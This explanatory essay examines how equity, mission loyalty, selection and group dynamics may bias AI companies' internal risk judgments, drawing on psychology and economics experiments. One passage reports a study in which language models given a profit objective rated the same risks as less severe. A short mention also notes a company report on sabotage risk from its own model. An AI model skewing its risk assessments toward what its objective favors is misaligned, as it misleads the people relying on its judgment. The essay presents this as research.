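# Motivated reasoning inside AI companies and the mechanisms that counter it

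## What motivated reasoning is and where AI companies judge risk

People engage in motivated reasoning when they reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true, while sincerely believing that they followed the evidence. This differs from lying because they have found arguments good enough to convince themselves.

Motivated reasoning matters in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable systems also largely judge how dangerous those systems are. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models and decide, under safety policies they wrote themselves, whether a model is fit for release. Many of the people making these decisions own part of the company, and many joined because they believed it would do good. Either fact could bias their judgment, but it is hard to establish whether it does, and by how much, because several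 other causes produce the same outward result.

### One verdict, five explanations

In an invented example, a company is a week away from launching a new model. Its safety policy promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold, in this case the ability to guide someone with a little biology training through making a dangerous virus. The safeguards would take two months to build. Six employees review the test results and see that the model passed two of the five tests. They wrongly conclude that it is below the threshold, and the launch goes ahead.

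Suppose the six examined the two passes closely, found signs that the model had seen some of the questions in training, and set those scores aside. Nobody examined the three failures as closely, although a time limit had cut the model off halfway through one of them. Every step was defensible, and all six would swear that they followed the evidence. But this was motivated reasoning, because they would have checked the failures too if the launch had been a year away.

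It could also have been an honest error. Perhaps the time limit was a bug that people would have missed even with a year to spare. Over many decisions, honest errors should sometimes hold back a harmless model, while errors from motivated reasoning tend to favor launching.

The makeup of the team may also have decided the matter. Two researchers who would have said the model had crossed the threshold left in the spring, and their replacements had always been less worried about biological risk. This is a selection effect, a difference in beliefs that arises from who joins, stays or is promoted, without anyone changing their mind. Under suppression, the doubters are still on the team. Two of the six think the model has crossed the threshold but keep quiet because their manager has promised the board a date, or they write a memo and the manager stops them from publishing it. In deliberate spin,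 the team leader believes that the model has crossed the threshold and writes that it has not.

An outsider sees only the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings, and it would contain the same sentence in all five cases. But the cases need different remedies. Better tests reduce honest error, protection for dissenters helps against suppression, and penalties may deter spin. None of these helps much when the six people already think they are being honest. More than one explanation can also apply at once, since a company can hire optimists, make them more optimistic, and discourage the rest from speaking.

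### Where staff judge risk

Staff make several smaller judgments before they reach a verdict like the one above, and what they hope is true can bias each one. They first design the tests, which means choosing the tasks, deciding how long to spend trying to get the model's best performance, and setting the score that will count as alarming. A team that spends three days on getting the best performance instead of three weeks will probably record lower scores, and few readers of the published score could tell that the team had spent less time.

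They then interpret the results. A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the software around it broke, and it may pass because it has the skill or because it memorized the answer. Somebody has to decide which explanation is right and when to stop investigating.

The next step is the risk determination, the company's formal judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold or is safe enough to use or release. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, a model could go ahead if the company found either that its abilities were far enough from the thresholds for the existing safeguards to suffice, or that it had passed a threshold but the stronger safeguards were already in place. "Far enough" leaves a good deal to judgment, and Anthropic, to its credit, has been open about this. In early 2026 it determined that its model Claude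 Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds, a decision for which it also surveyed some of its own staff. It said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Motivated reasoning has the most room in cases like this, because the answer depends more on who interprets the data when the data are inconclusive.

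Staff then write up the decision in a system card or a risk report, which is a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is acceptably low. They choose which doubts to mention and how prominently. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the company's current system in detail. Its risk reports appear every three to six months and cover threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. Anthropic means them to be candid even about a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Disclosing this is sensible, but it also gives the writers two standards, and a model that looks bad by one may look acceptable by the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) has sections on what the company may redact and how it selects external reviewers, which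 are also matters of judgment.

Finally, a company can revise the safety framework itself. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. On February 24, 2026, the company released a substantially rewritten version 3.0. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had, in almost every conversation about the policy, called it an explicit commitment and invited the critic to hold the company to it. The rewrite may have been justified by what the company had learned in the two and a half years since it made its first promises. But a biased revision affects every later model, not just one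 as a biased reading of a test would.

### Money

Commercial and mission incentives affect all these judgments. People have a commercial incentive when they stand to make money, advance their careers or keep their company in business if a system is judged safe enough to build or sell. A mission incentive is the wish to keep believing that one's organization does good, for example that it must lead because rivals are less careful.

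The commercial incentive works largely through equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in one's employer, which rise and fall with the company's value. Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each and a closing price that day of $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) counts about 1.8 billion employee stock options, based on the company's filings. These options let the holder buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average, so the average option was worth about $80 at the offer price. Employees also held more than 1.1 billion other equity awards.

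Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, put employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. That average overstates the typical holding because early hires own so much of the total. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each. That is about half the staff, so the typical holding is probably near $10 million, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost its owner about $1 million. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half of it exposed to the share price for longer.

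It is unclear how much of this depends on any single risk determination. The share price swings widely anyway. Nine days after the listing, the company's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Still, delaying a leading model by two months is expensive for a company growing this fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, and considers the quarter disappointing.

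Observers also disagree about whether Anthropic's survival is at stake. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, described the company as unprofitable under standard accounting rules, committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, and likely to run through its cash quickly unless it can raise more. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion but considered the company profitable, with $131 billion on hand, and attributed its reported loss to an accounting revaluation caused by the rising stock. On either account, Anthropic can meet its commitments only if sales keep growing or investors keep providing money.

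Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so at least four in five of the present staff joined after that. If opinion inside the company about risk has shifted since 2024, selection through hiring could account for the whole shift without any motivated reasoning.

Some arrangements may reduce the influence of these financial incentives. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. By Fore's estimate of $19.9 billion apiece, that would leave each of them about $4 billion, and a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they care about. The company's legal form may also help. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance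 stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. The company intends the trust to be independent, and its trustees are to have no financial interest. Mowshowitz reads the same document as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trustees also choose directors, not the people who design the tests and read the results, and those people still own shares.

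### Mission

A person with no shares could still want the model to pass. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI chiefly because they felt its leadership did not take safety seriously enough. A spokesperson described Anthropic's aim as "a race to the top on safety," in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and rivals have to compete on care. The argument for staying at the front is roughly that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, and a careful company can influence how others build it only if it has a leading model. By this reasoning, falling behind is itself a danger to the world.

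Each step may be true, and together they give a conscientious employee a safety reason to hope for a low score, since every month of delay gives someone who may be less careful time to get ahead. The mission incentive is harder to notice than the commercial one because people know to distrust their interest in money but less often think to distrust their wish to protect humanity. The belief also shapes policy. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort, not on its own.

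Anthropic publicly warns about the dangers of its product despite these pressures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. These warnings are evidence against the crude theory that anyone with enough equity will call AI harmless, but they are weaker evidence about how the company makes particular risk determinations. The argument that a careful company should lead AI development depends on AI in general being dangerous and the company's own models being safe enough, so a person can comfortably hold both beliefs and have a motive for each. Mowshowitz also thought that the prospectus played the danger down "quite a lot."

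### What the accusation can establish

A belief can be true even if the person who holds it has a motive to believe it. An employee with $10 million in shares may be right that a model is safe. But the motive gives outsiders a reason to put less weight on the employee's word and to examine the argument instead. The motive matters little when anyone can check the evidence, and more when the data are confidential or the judgment is subjective, because outsiders then have to rely mostly on the employee's word.

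Critics have incentives too, as a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2026 illustrates. It began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a startup whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. The essay criticized the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A commenter, Nick Laing, called the essay's arguments reasonable but found them hard to trust from people whose business is to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic "cuts both ways." Bouchard wrote that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, that donations would very likely stop if the two announced that the risk was very low, and that their experience would not transfer to other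 work.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, disputed the size of the incentive. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares were not earning much by the standards of the field, where a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks, started at $310,000 to $460,000 plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, he added, would probably become a billionaire if the startup succeeded. Another commenter, David T, replied that such salaries are enormous compared with those in most charitable or academic work, and that both camps profit from the belief that AI matters a great deal. Yudkowsky cited his record of sharply changing MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and again in the early 2020s, and said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

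Barnett did not think that money had swayed Yudkowsky, and denied being swayed by it. Barnett had publicly argued against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before planning any company, and could have profited more quietly by saying nothing. A commenter, Nick K., replied that this was a defense against the charge of lying, whereas motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and people will accept real losses to keep a flattering story about themselves. That seems to answer the point about saying nothing. The dates are better evidence, because a financial stake cannot create a belief that came before it, although it can make the belief harder to give up later.

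Bouchard was right that either side can accuse the other of motivated reasoning, though as Kwa correctly noted, the sums of money at stake are unequal. The useful figure is how much a person would lose by changing their mind, which salary alone does not show. Even an exact figure would not settle whether Yudkowsky or Barnett is correct about AI, or whether money influenced either of them. Bouchard eventually acknowledged this and gave everyone the benefit of the doubt.

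To show bias, and not just a motive for it, a researcher has to show that judgment changes with the stake while the facts stay the same. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models given a profit objective identified the same risks in the same evidence but rated them less severe. Someone with more to lose from a delay may reasonably demand stronger proof before ordering one, without misjudging the danger. But a change in the estimate of the danger itself shows that the stake has affected judgment. The models' ratings shifted only when their objective favored one answer. They shifted toward that answer, and the shift was larger when the instruction was more forceful.

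Language models don't face the financial pressures that employees do, but the same test can be applied to people. The invented company would randomly assign reviewers to hold shares or not, then give both groups the same five results. Real companies do not run their launches that way. The tests, the staff and the model all change from one launch to the next, so a more relaxed verdict may be correct. Comparing insiders' and outsiders' judgments of the same evidence removes some of these problems, but not selection bias, because the company chose its insiders. Comparing the same people's ratings before and after they acquired a stake would also deal with selection bias, provided they rated the same evidence and learned nothing new about it in between.

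## Theories of how pay and mission can bend judgment

People can't believe something just because they would like it to be true. An employee who hopes that a model is safe still needs reasons to believe it, so a theory of motivated reasoning has to explain how that hope leads to reasons the employee sincerely finds convincing. Two other questions are how a whole company could make the same error in judgment and whether a mission could bias judgment as money does.

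### How a wish finds its reasons

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the classic psychological account. It distinguishes an accuracy goal, which is wanting the right answer, whatever it is, from a directional goal, which is wanting a particular answer. Even people with a directional goal try to be rational, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

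One of the six reviewers at the invented company hopes that the new model is below the threshold. At first, this hope may only lead the reviewer to ask "Is it below?" instead of "Is it above?" People who test a hypothesis tend to look for cases that fit it, even when they have nothing at stake. The reviewer therefore remembers the time the model botched a lab protocol and an earlier test that exaggerated a model's abilities. The reviewer then forms a new belief from these memories, perhaps that written tests are a poor measure of practical skill.

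The hope also affects how much proof people require, which is why the six reviewers examined the two passes more closely than the three failures. They didn't notice the bias because they couldn't know which memories and doubts would have come to mind if they had hoped for the opposite result.

Kunda stressed the limits of this process. In one experiment, people who had endorsed police brutality on campus became less opposed to it than others but still opposed it. On this account, people with a stake in the result should judge a model that is slightly above a risk threshold to be slightly below it much more often than they judge an obviously dangerous model to be safe.

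Indirect evidence leaves more room for motivated reasoning because it takes more assumptions to reach a conclusion from it. To judge the danger of a homemade virus from a model's test score, a reviewer has to guess whether a novice would follow the model's instructions correctly and whether the test resembles real lab work. Experts can defend several answers to each question, so the reviewer can pick the convenient one every time. If twenty novices had completed a harmless version of the work with the model's help, the reviewer would have much less choice. Vague wording has a similar effect. Kunda cites research in which people rated themselves above average mostly on traits with several possible meanings, and did so less when the researchers fixed the definition. The invented company's threshold refers to someone with "a little biology training," which could mean a school course or two years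 of a degree.

However, motivated reasoning may be harder when there is very little evidence. Men who expected to date a woman usually liked her better in advance, but not in a study that told them little more than her tastes in food and colors. Kunda inferred that people need some information they can use to justify what they want to believe. A reviewer with hundreds of pages of mixed results has plenty of such information.

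Kunda also suspected that trying harder to be accurate could make the bias worse, since people who would face serious consequences for a mistake may put more work into justifying the answer they want. Nobody had seriously tested this by 1990. In the experiments she reviewed, asking people how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result stopped them from judging unwelcome research more harshly, but telling them to be objective did not.

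The main objection to these theories is that expectations can lead people to the same conclusions as wishes. A smoker who doubts a report on smoking may have thought cigarettes harmless all along, and a researcher who never worried much about AI would look hard for flaws in an alarming score even if they owned no shares. Kunda conceded that many of the studies could be explained this way, so she relied on those that randomly assigned people to want one answer or another, where prior beliefs should balance out.

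### When one person's denial spreads

Kunda's account concerns one person at a time. If six reviewers each made their own convenient mistakes, a frank discussion might correct some of them. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model to find out when a group instead reinforces its members' mistakes. He deliberately left out the usual ways colleagues influence each other. In the model, everyone sees the same news, so nobody can learn from what others do, and one person's effort does not make another's more productive.

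In the model, each member of a group decides whether to put effort into a joint project, at a cost c. A share α of each person's payoff depends on their own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on the average effort of the others. Effort is worth H if the project is in a good state and L if it is in a bad one. While people wait for the outcome, they enjoy good prospects and dread bad ones, and this feeling is worth s times the payoff they expect. When bad news arrives, a person can accept it and stop working, or deny it and carry on. Denial can mean forgetting the news, explaining it away or choosing not to think about it.

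A small example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of colleagues. Suppose c = 1, α = 0.2, H = 10, L = −5 and s = 0.18, and the initial chance of good news was 90 percent. The news is bad. Someone who habitually faces facts fully trusts a memory of good news, while someone who habitually denies bad news knows the memory may be false and is only 90 percent confident in it.

| Colleagues | This person | Effort | Real payoff | Anticipation | Total |
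|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept the news | accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accept the news | denies it | −1 | −1 | +1.80 | −0.20 |
| deny the news | accepts it | 0 | −4 | −0.72 | −4.72 |
| deny the news | denies it | −1 | −5 | +1.53 | −4.47 |

Denial lowers this person's payoff by 0.20 when their colleagues are realists, so they face the facts, but raises it by 0.25 when their colleagues are deniers, so they join in. The deniers' mistake lowers this person's payoff by 4 whether or not this person joins in, and denial removes only the dread of that loss. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, although each member of the realistic group ends up with a payoff of 0 and each member of the deluded group with −4.47.

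To get the general condition, let λ be the share of colleagues who accept the news and r the credence that a denier gives to the good state. Leaving out discounting and any direct cost of forgetting, the gain from denial is

−c + (1 + s)αL + s·r·[H − L + (1 − α)λL].

The colleagues affect the gain only through λ, which the formula multiplies by L. If L is negative, the gain rises as λ falls, so each person in denial makes denial more attractive to the others. If L is positive, the gain shrinks as λ falls, because the colleagues' optimism makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou calls this the principle of "Mutually Assured Delusion." With L = 2 in the example, the gain falls from about 1.0 to 0.8 once the colleagues are in denial. The gain also depends on how much the payoff depends on others. If the payoff depended entirely on the person's own effort, the gain in the original example would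 be about −4.2, and nobody would choose denial.

Both patterns can be stable only if (1 − q)(H − L) is smaller than (1 − α)(−L), where q is the initial chance of good news. In this example the two sides are 1.5 and 4, so the condition holds by a wide margin. But s must also lie between 0.16 and 0.20, because everyone faces facts below that range and everyone denies them above it. The example therefore shows that contagion is possible, but not that it is common.

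Bénabou also found that beliefs in a hierarchy tend to spread downward, because a worker usually suffers more from a manager's delusion than the manager does from the worker's. He found that a group in denial may refuse to hear a dissenter, even though its members would have wanted to protect dissent before the bad news came.

An AI company has some of the features that make denial likely to spread between colleagues in the model. The value of an employee's shares depends mostly on what thousands of other people do, and restrictions on selling make it hard to get out. But denial spreads this way only if colleagues' recklessness leaves the employee worse off, which makes L negative. If a reckless launch endangers strangers but raises the share price, the employee gains and L is positive. L is negative if a disaster would ruin the company, or if the employee would be horrified by the harm.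 Contagious denial may therefore be more of a danger among conscientious people than among cynical ones.

Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm, but he cited research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than were real estate lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. This is good evidence that they sincerely believed in the housing market, because someone who privately expected a crash would hardly have bought. It is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, since people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business.

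### Selection and the responsible employee

Selection can produce a large difference in beliefs without any self-deception. Suppose qualified people are evenly split among estimates of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Their average is 15.2 percent. If only people at 10 percent or below are willing to work at an AI company, its staff average 5.3 percent, about a third as much, even though nobody has changed their mind. If half of the people at 20 and 40 percent also joined, the staff would average 11.5 percent, still below the average for all qualified people.

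None of this shows that the staff are wrong. If the five estimates differ mainly by chance, the average of all five is probably a better guide than the average of the lowest three. But if the lower estimates come from a better understanding of the technology, the staff may be closer to the truth.

Selection can also change employees' views after they join. A new employee who puts the risk at 10 percent and learns that colleagues put it at 1 and 5 percent may treat their views as evidence and lower the estimate. This would be sensible if the colleagues were a random sample of experts, but their views helped determine whether they took the job.

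*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a LessWrong post by Vojta Kovarik, argues that a company can take risks that almost none of its staff would accept. Kovarik observes that, in purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy. In his example, an AI company must choose between option A, which has a 10 percent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, and option B, which is certain to lose the company 20 percent of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, A costs a tenth of that value on average and B costs a fifth. A company that followed its financial interests would choose A, though virtually every employee might prefer B.

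Kovarik suggests several ways the company could still get its staff to go along. It could hire people who underestimate the 10 percent or are too shy to object, divide the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk to each other, or replace anyone who refuses to cooperate. An employee who expects a more compliant replacement may see no point in objecting alone, even if everyone else privately shares the objection. Nobody has to plan any of this, since ordinary competition favors companies whose habits protect their revenue. Kovarik offers the list as proof that such a company could exist and doesn't claim that it describes how AI companies work.

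The commenter leogao, writing from experience at OpenAI, thought that selective hiring was "very real." People who worry a lot about extinction often refuse to join, and many who join later leave, largely because of stress. But leogao doubted that dividing up information made much difference, and could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, in complicated circumstances. Most of the others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. Another commenter replied that if a company's signals about safety keep worried people from applying and make worried staff feel sidelined, the company is in effect filtering them out. The two commenters disagree mainly over how much responsibility the company bears for these departures.

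leogao also said that alignment work gets a large boost inside the company if it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. This could bias a company's picture of the risk even if everyone read the evidence fairly, because nobody would have gathered much evidence about more distant dangers.

The strongest objection to Kovarik's example came from a commenter who thought that many employees would not prefer Option B, because they believe their company's bankruptcy would give power to someone less responsible. They therefore accept the risk to reduce a larger one. The commenter considered this at least as important as Kovarik's mechanisms and wasn't sure the reasoning was wrong, but found it worrying that people at so many companies believed it. They can't all be right if each means that their company is more responsible than its average rival.

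Kovarik and a commenter also agreed that if an investigation finds no biased hiring, a critic can always say that the real mechanism is more indirect. An explanation that fits every result is not worth much, so critics need to say in advance which hiring data would count against theirs.

### Mission without money

An employee with no shares can still have a lot to lose by concluding that the company does harm. In the cognitive dissonance research that Kunda reviews, people who act against their beliefs often change the beliefs to match. This happens mainly when they chose freely and could foresee bad consequences, because the act then threatens their image of themselves as decent and intelligent. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone and takes a job building it, despite having other good offers, meets both conditions. They can leave, live with the discomfort, or come to believe that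 the work makes the world safer. A high salary might weaken this particular pressure by giving them another explanation for having taken the job.

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he described his own situation unusually openly in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the company was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He distinguished the distorting effect of salary and equity from the effect of a possible echo chamber and from the limits on what he could say in public. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave. But he would not promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but it means a later change in his views would be hard to interpret, even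 for him.

Moral licensing is a different mechanism, which Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, describe as a bias that lets people behave immorally without threatening their moral self-image. A team that has just published a frank risk report might feel entitled to be less thorough on the next test. This need not involve motivated reasoning as defined here, because the team could see the danger clearly and still feel that it had earned some leniency.

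The evidence for moral licensing has weakened over time. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* tried to correct for journals' preference for positive results and got −0.05 by one method and 0.18 by another. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, found an effect of 0.51 when other people were watching and essentially none when nobody was. Given its size, it is probably the best guide to when licensing occurs. It suggests that a good reputation affects what people think they can get away with in front of others more than what they privately believe.

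Sacrifice may even make later lapses less likely. Donnelly (2024) notes that good deeds tend to license later lapses when they require no sacrifice and to produce consistency when they do, though researchers don't understand the pattern well. Ferguson (2024) also found that past good behavior sometimes led to lapses and sometimes to more good behavior. An employee who gave up a great deal to work on safety may therefore be more prone to cognitive dissonance than to moral licensing.

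The closest research on loyalty concerns charities. De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, linked idealizing an organization's mission, morals and people to unethical behavior that its staff consider justified. *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* tests three possible routes to such behavior, which it calls moral justification, moral superiority and moral naivety. At an AI company, staff might think that a launch is right because it serves the mission, that strict rules are meant for less careful developers, or that a trusted colleague's test doesn't need checking. De Bruin Cardoso warns particularly about moral naivety, because people who assume that colleagues will always act ethically can underestimate the need for oversight. AI companies pay far more than charities and face much stronger competition, so these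 findings may not fully apply to them.

Bénabou's model can also account for loyalty. He notes that social identity, like a joint payoff, can tie a person's welfare to what the rest of the group does. In the example, an employee who owned no shares but identified completely with the company could have the same low α as a large shareholder, and the same reason to join colleagues in denial.

### What would tell the theories apart

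Suppose the invented company bought all of its reviewers' shares for cash at a fixed price. If the shares had been biasing them in the way Kunda describes, the reviewers should now see more danger in ambiguous new results and about as much as before in clear ones. If selection explains their optimism, nothing should change, because they already held their opinions when they joined. Little should change if the cause is identity or loyalty, because they still work for the same company and believe in the same mission.

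If selection explains why staff are less worried than people who stayed away, the risk estimates that staff recorded before they were hired should already be lower, and they should not fall after staff join. Carlsmith published many of his views on AI before he went to Anthropic, so his case is easier to check than most.

Bénabou's model predicts that when people's fortunes are closely tied together, worse news can push a realistic group into denial, because the damage that deluded colleagues would do becomes more painful to think about. Under the model, two companies with the same evidence and pay could also settle on opposite beliefs. A team's private estimates might shift after a change of manager, but this would support the model only if the new manager knew nothing that the team didn't.

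An anonymous poll would help test Kovarik's argument that staff go along because objecting alone is useless. If he is right, many employees would privately oppose what the company is doing. If they have instead convinced themselves that it is justified, their anonymous answers should match what they say in meetings.

If licensing is at work, standards should slip soon after an easy, well-publicized good deed, and slip less if the deed was demanding or long ago. To test for bias from loyalty, the company could give reviewers the same test report, with an admired colleague's name on some copies and a stranger's on others, and compare how many errors they catch. A bias that comes from identity should be strongest in people who freely took the job while believing that the technology was dangerous. It should fade when they have another way to think well of themselves, as attitude change did in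 the dissonance experiments.

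## Experiments on stakes and judgment

Unlike AI companies, laboratory researchers assign stakes at random, though on a small scale. They randomly choose which answer each person will profit from, show everyone the same evidence and compare the judgments. The groups should start with the same beliefs on average, and nobody chooses a side, so selection can't explain a difference between their judgments.

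### Plaintiffs and defendants

One of the best-known of these experiments uses a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from the driver whose car had hit him. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant within 94 pairs of people. Everyone read the same case file and privately predicted what a judge had awarded after reading it, with a small bonus for accuracy. The pairs then tried to negotiate a settlement.

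Half of the pairs learned their sides before they read the file. In these pairs, the plaintiffs predicted $18,555 more than the defendants on average, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The other half learned their sides after reading but before predicting. Their predictions differed by $6,936, and 6 percent failed to settle.

The gap was nearly two-thirds smaller among people who read the file before learning their side, which shows that much of the bias arises during reading. Everyone knew their side by the time they made a prediction, so the two gaps should have been about the same if people had only adjusted their final answers to suit it. Someone who already knows that they are the plaintiff probably studies the driver's mistakes and skims the motorcyclist's. The six reviewers at the invented AI company knew the launch date before the first test result came in, so their position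 resembles that of the pairs with the larger gap.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on laboratory computers and got largely similar results. The bias seems to affect professionals too. Stark and Milyavsky, who assigned 468 law students to opposing sides of an injury case, note that earlier research found self-serving judgments of fairness among practicing lawyers as well as students.

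It is less clear that wishing caused the gap. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) points out that people who expect to bargain may read the file for arguments they can use, then base their predictions on the parts they remember best. That would bias them even if they didn't care who won. If wishing is the cause, it would help for an AI company to take away a reviewer's shares. If preparing a case is the cause, the employee who writes the argument for launching a model would be biased even without shares, so the company would do better to have somebody else judge the evidence.

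### Auditors and hired agents

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for this kind of bias in professional auditors, whose training and concern for their reputation might help them resist it. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five descriptions of aggressive bookkeeping on which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and they approved 29 percent of the accounts. The other half imagined that they worked for an outside investor, and they approved 21 percent.

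That gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about four times in a hundred. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is stronger evidence than it would be if the researchers had tried hard to bias the auditors. They had only named an imaginary employer, and the auditors had no money at stake and nobody to answer to. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias." More experienced auditors did no better.

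Two further experiments tested what people privately believed. Each had 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents read about a company for sale and advised their clients on the price. Each agent then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by eight professors of accounting and finance.

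In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The difference is more than a standard deviation. Since the agents could only lose money by slanting a private figure, they probably believed what they wrote. They knew that their role had affected them but not how much. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

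Surprisingly, the gap between the two sides did not differ significantly whether agents received a flat fee, earned more if the price favored their client, or hoped that the client would reward them with future business. In the second experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million. Whether the agents had chatted with their clients, merely sat beside them or never met them made little difference.

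An agent on a flat fee has a side but no financial stake in it, so this result is the best laboratory parallel to a mission incentive. Working for someone was enough to change what people believed. Money may still have an effect, because the first experiment had 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, and could easily have missed a sizable one. The agents had also read their client's slanted valuation before writing their own, which may have pulled their estimates toward it, but the two sides still differed after Moore and colleagues adjusted for the clients' figures.

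### Farmers and bakers

Plaintiffs and agents had a case to argue, so testing whether a wish alone can change a belief requires a task with no arguments in it. Bar-Hillel and Budescu argued in 1995 that early experiments of this kind had shown only that people bet more aggressively on outcomes they wanted, without thinking those outcomes more likely.

Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later date. Some students were "Farmers," who earned £1 more for every £1,000 the price rose, and the others were "Bakers," who earned £1 less. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy. On a scale from £4,000 to £16,000, the Farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than the Bakers'. This figure excludes 13 students who later admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. With them included, the gap was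 £390.

The gap was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident. If the students had thought the task was hopeless and simply named a price they would like, the gap should have been largest among the least confident.

The experiment also tested two theories of why wishes affect beliefs. In one family of theories, people in effect choose how far to deceive themselves by weighing the pleasure of hope against the cost of a mistake. Bénabou's model belongs to this family. The rival theory holds that wishes leak into beliefs whatever the cost. Let κ be the stake (how much a person's earnings change with the price), σ² the variance of their uncertainty about the price, and α the size of the accuracy bonus. The best-known theory of the first kind predicts that

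gap ∝ κσ²/α,

whereas Mayraz's own theory predicts that

gap ∝ κσ².

Only the first formula includes the bonus. When the maximum bonus was £1, the gap was £298. The first formula predicts that a £5 maximum would cut the gap to about £60, but in those sessions it was £645. The increase may well be due to chance, but the data are hard to reconcile with a fall to £60. Both formulas also predict a larger gap when people are less certain, and it was indeed larger for the more puzzling half of the charts (£635) than for the rest (£269).

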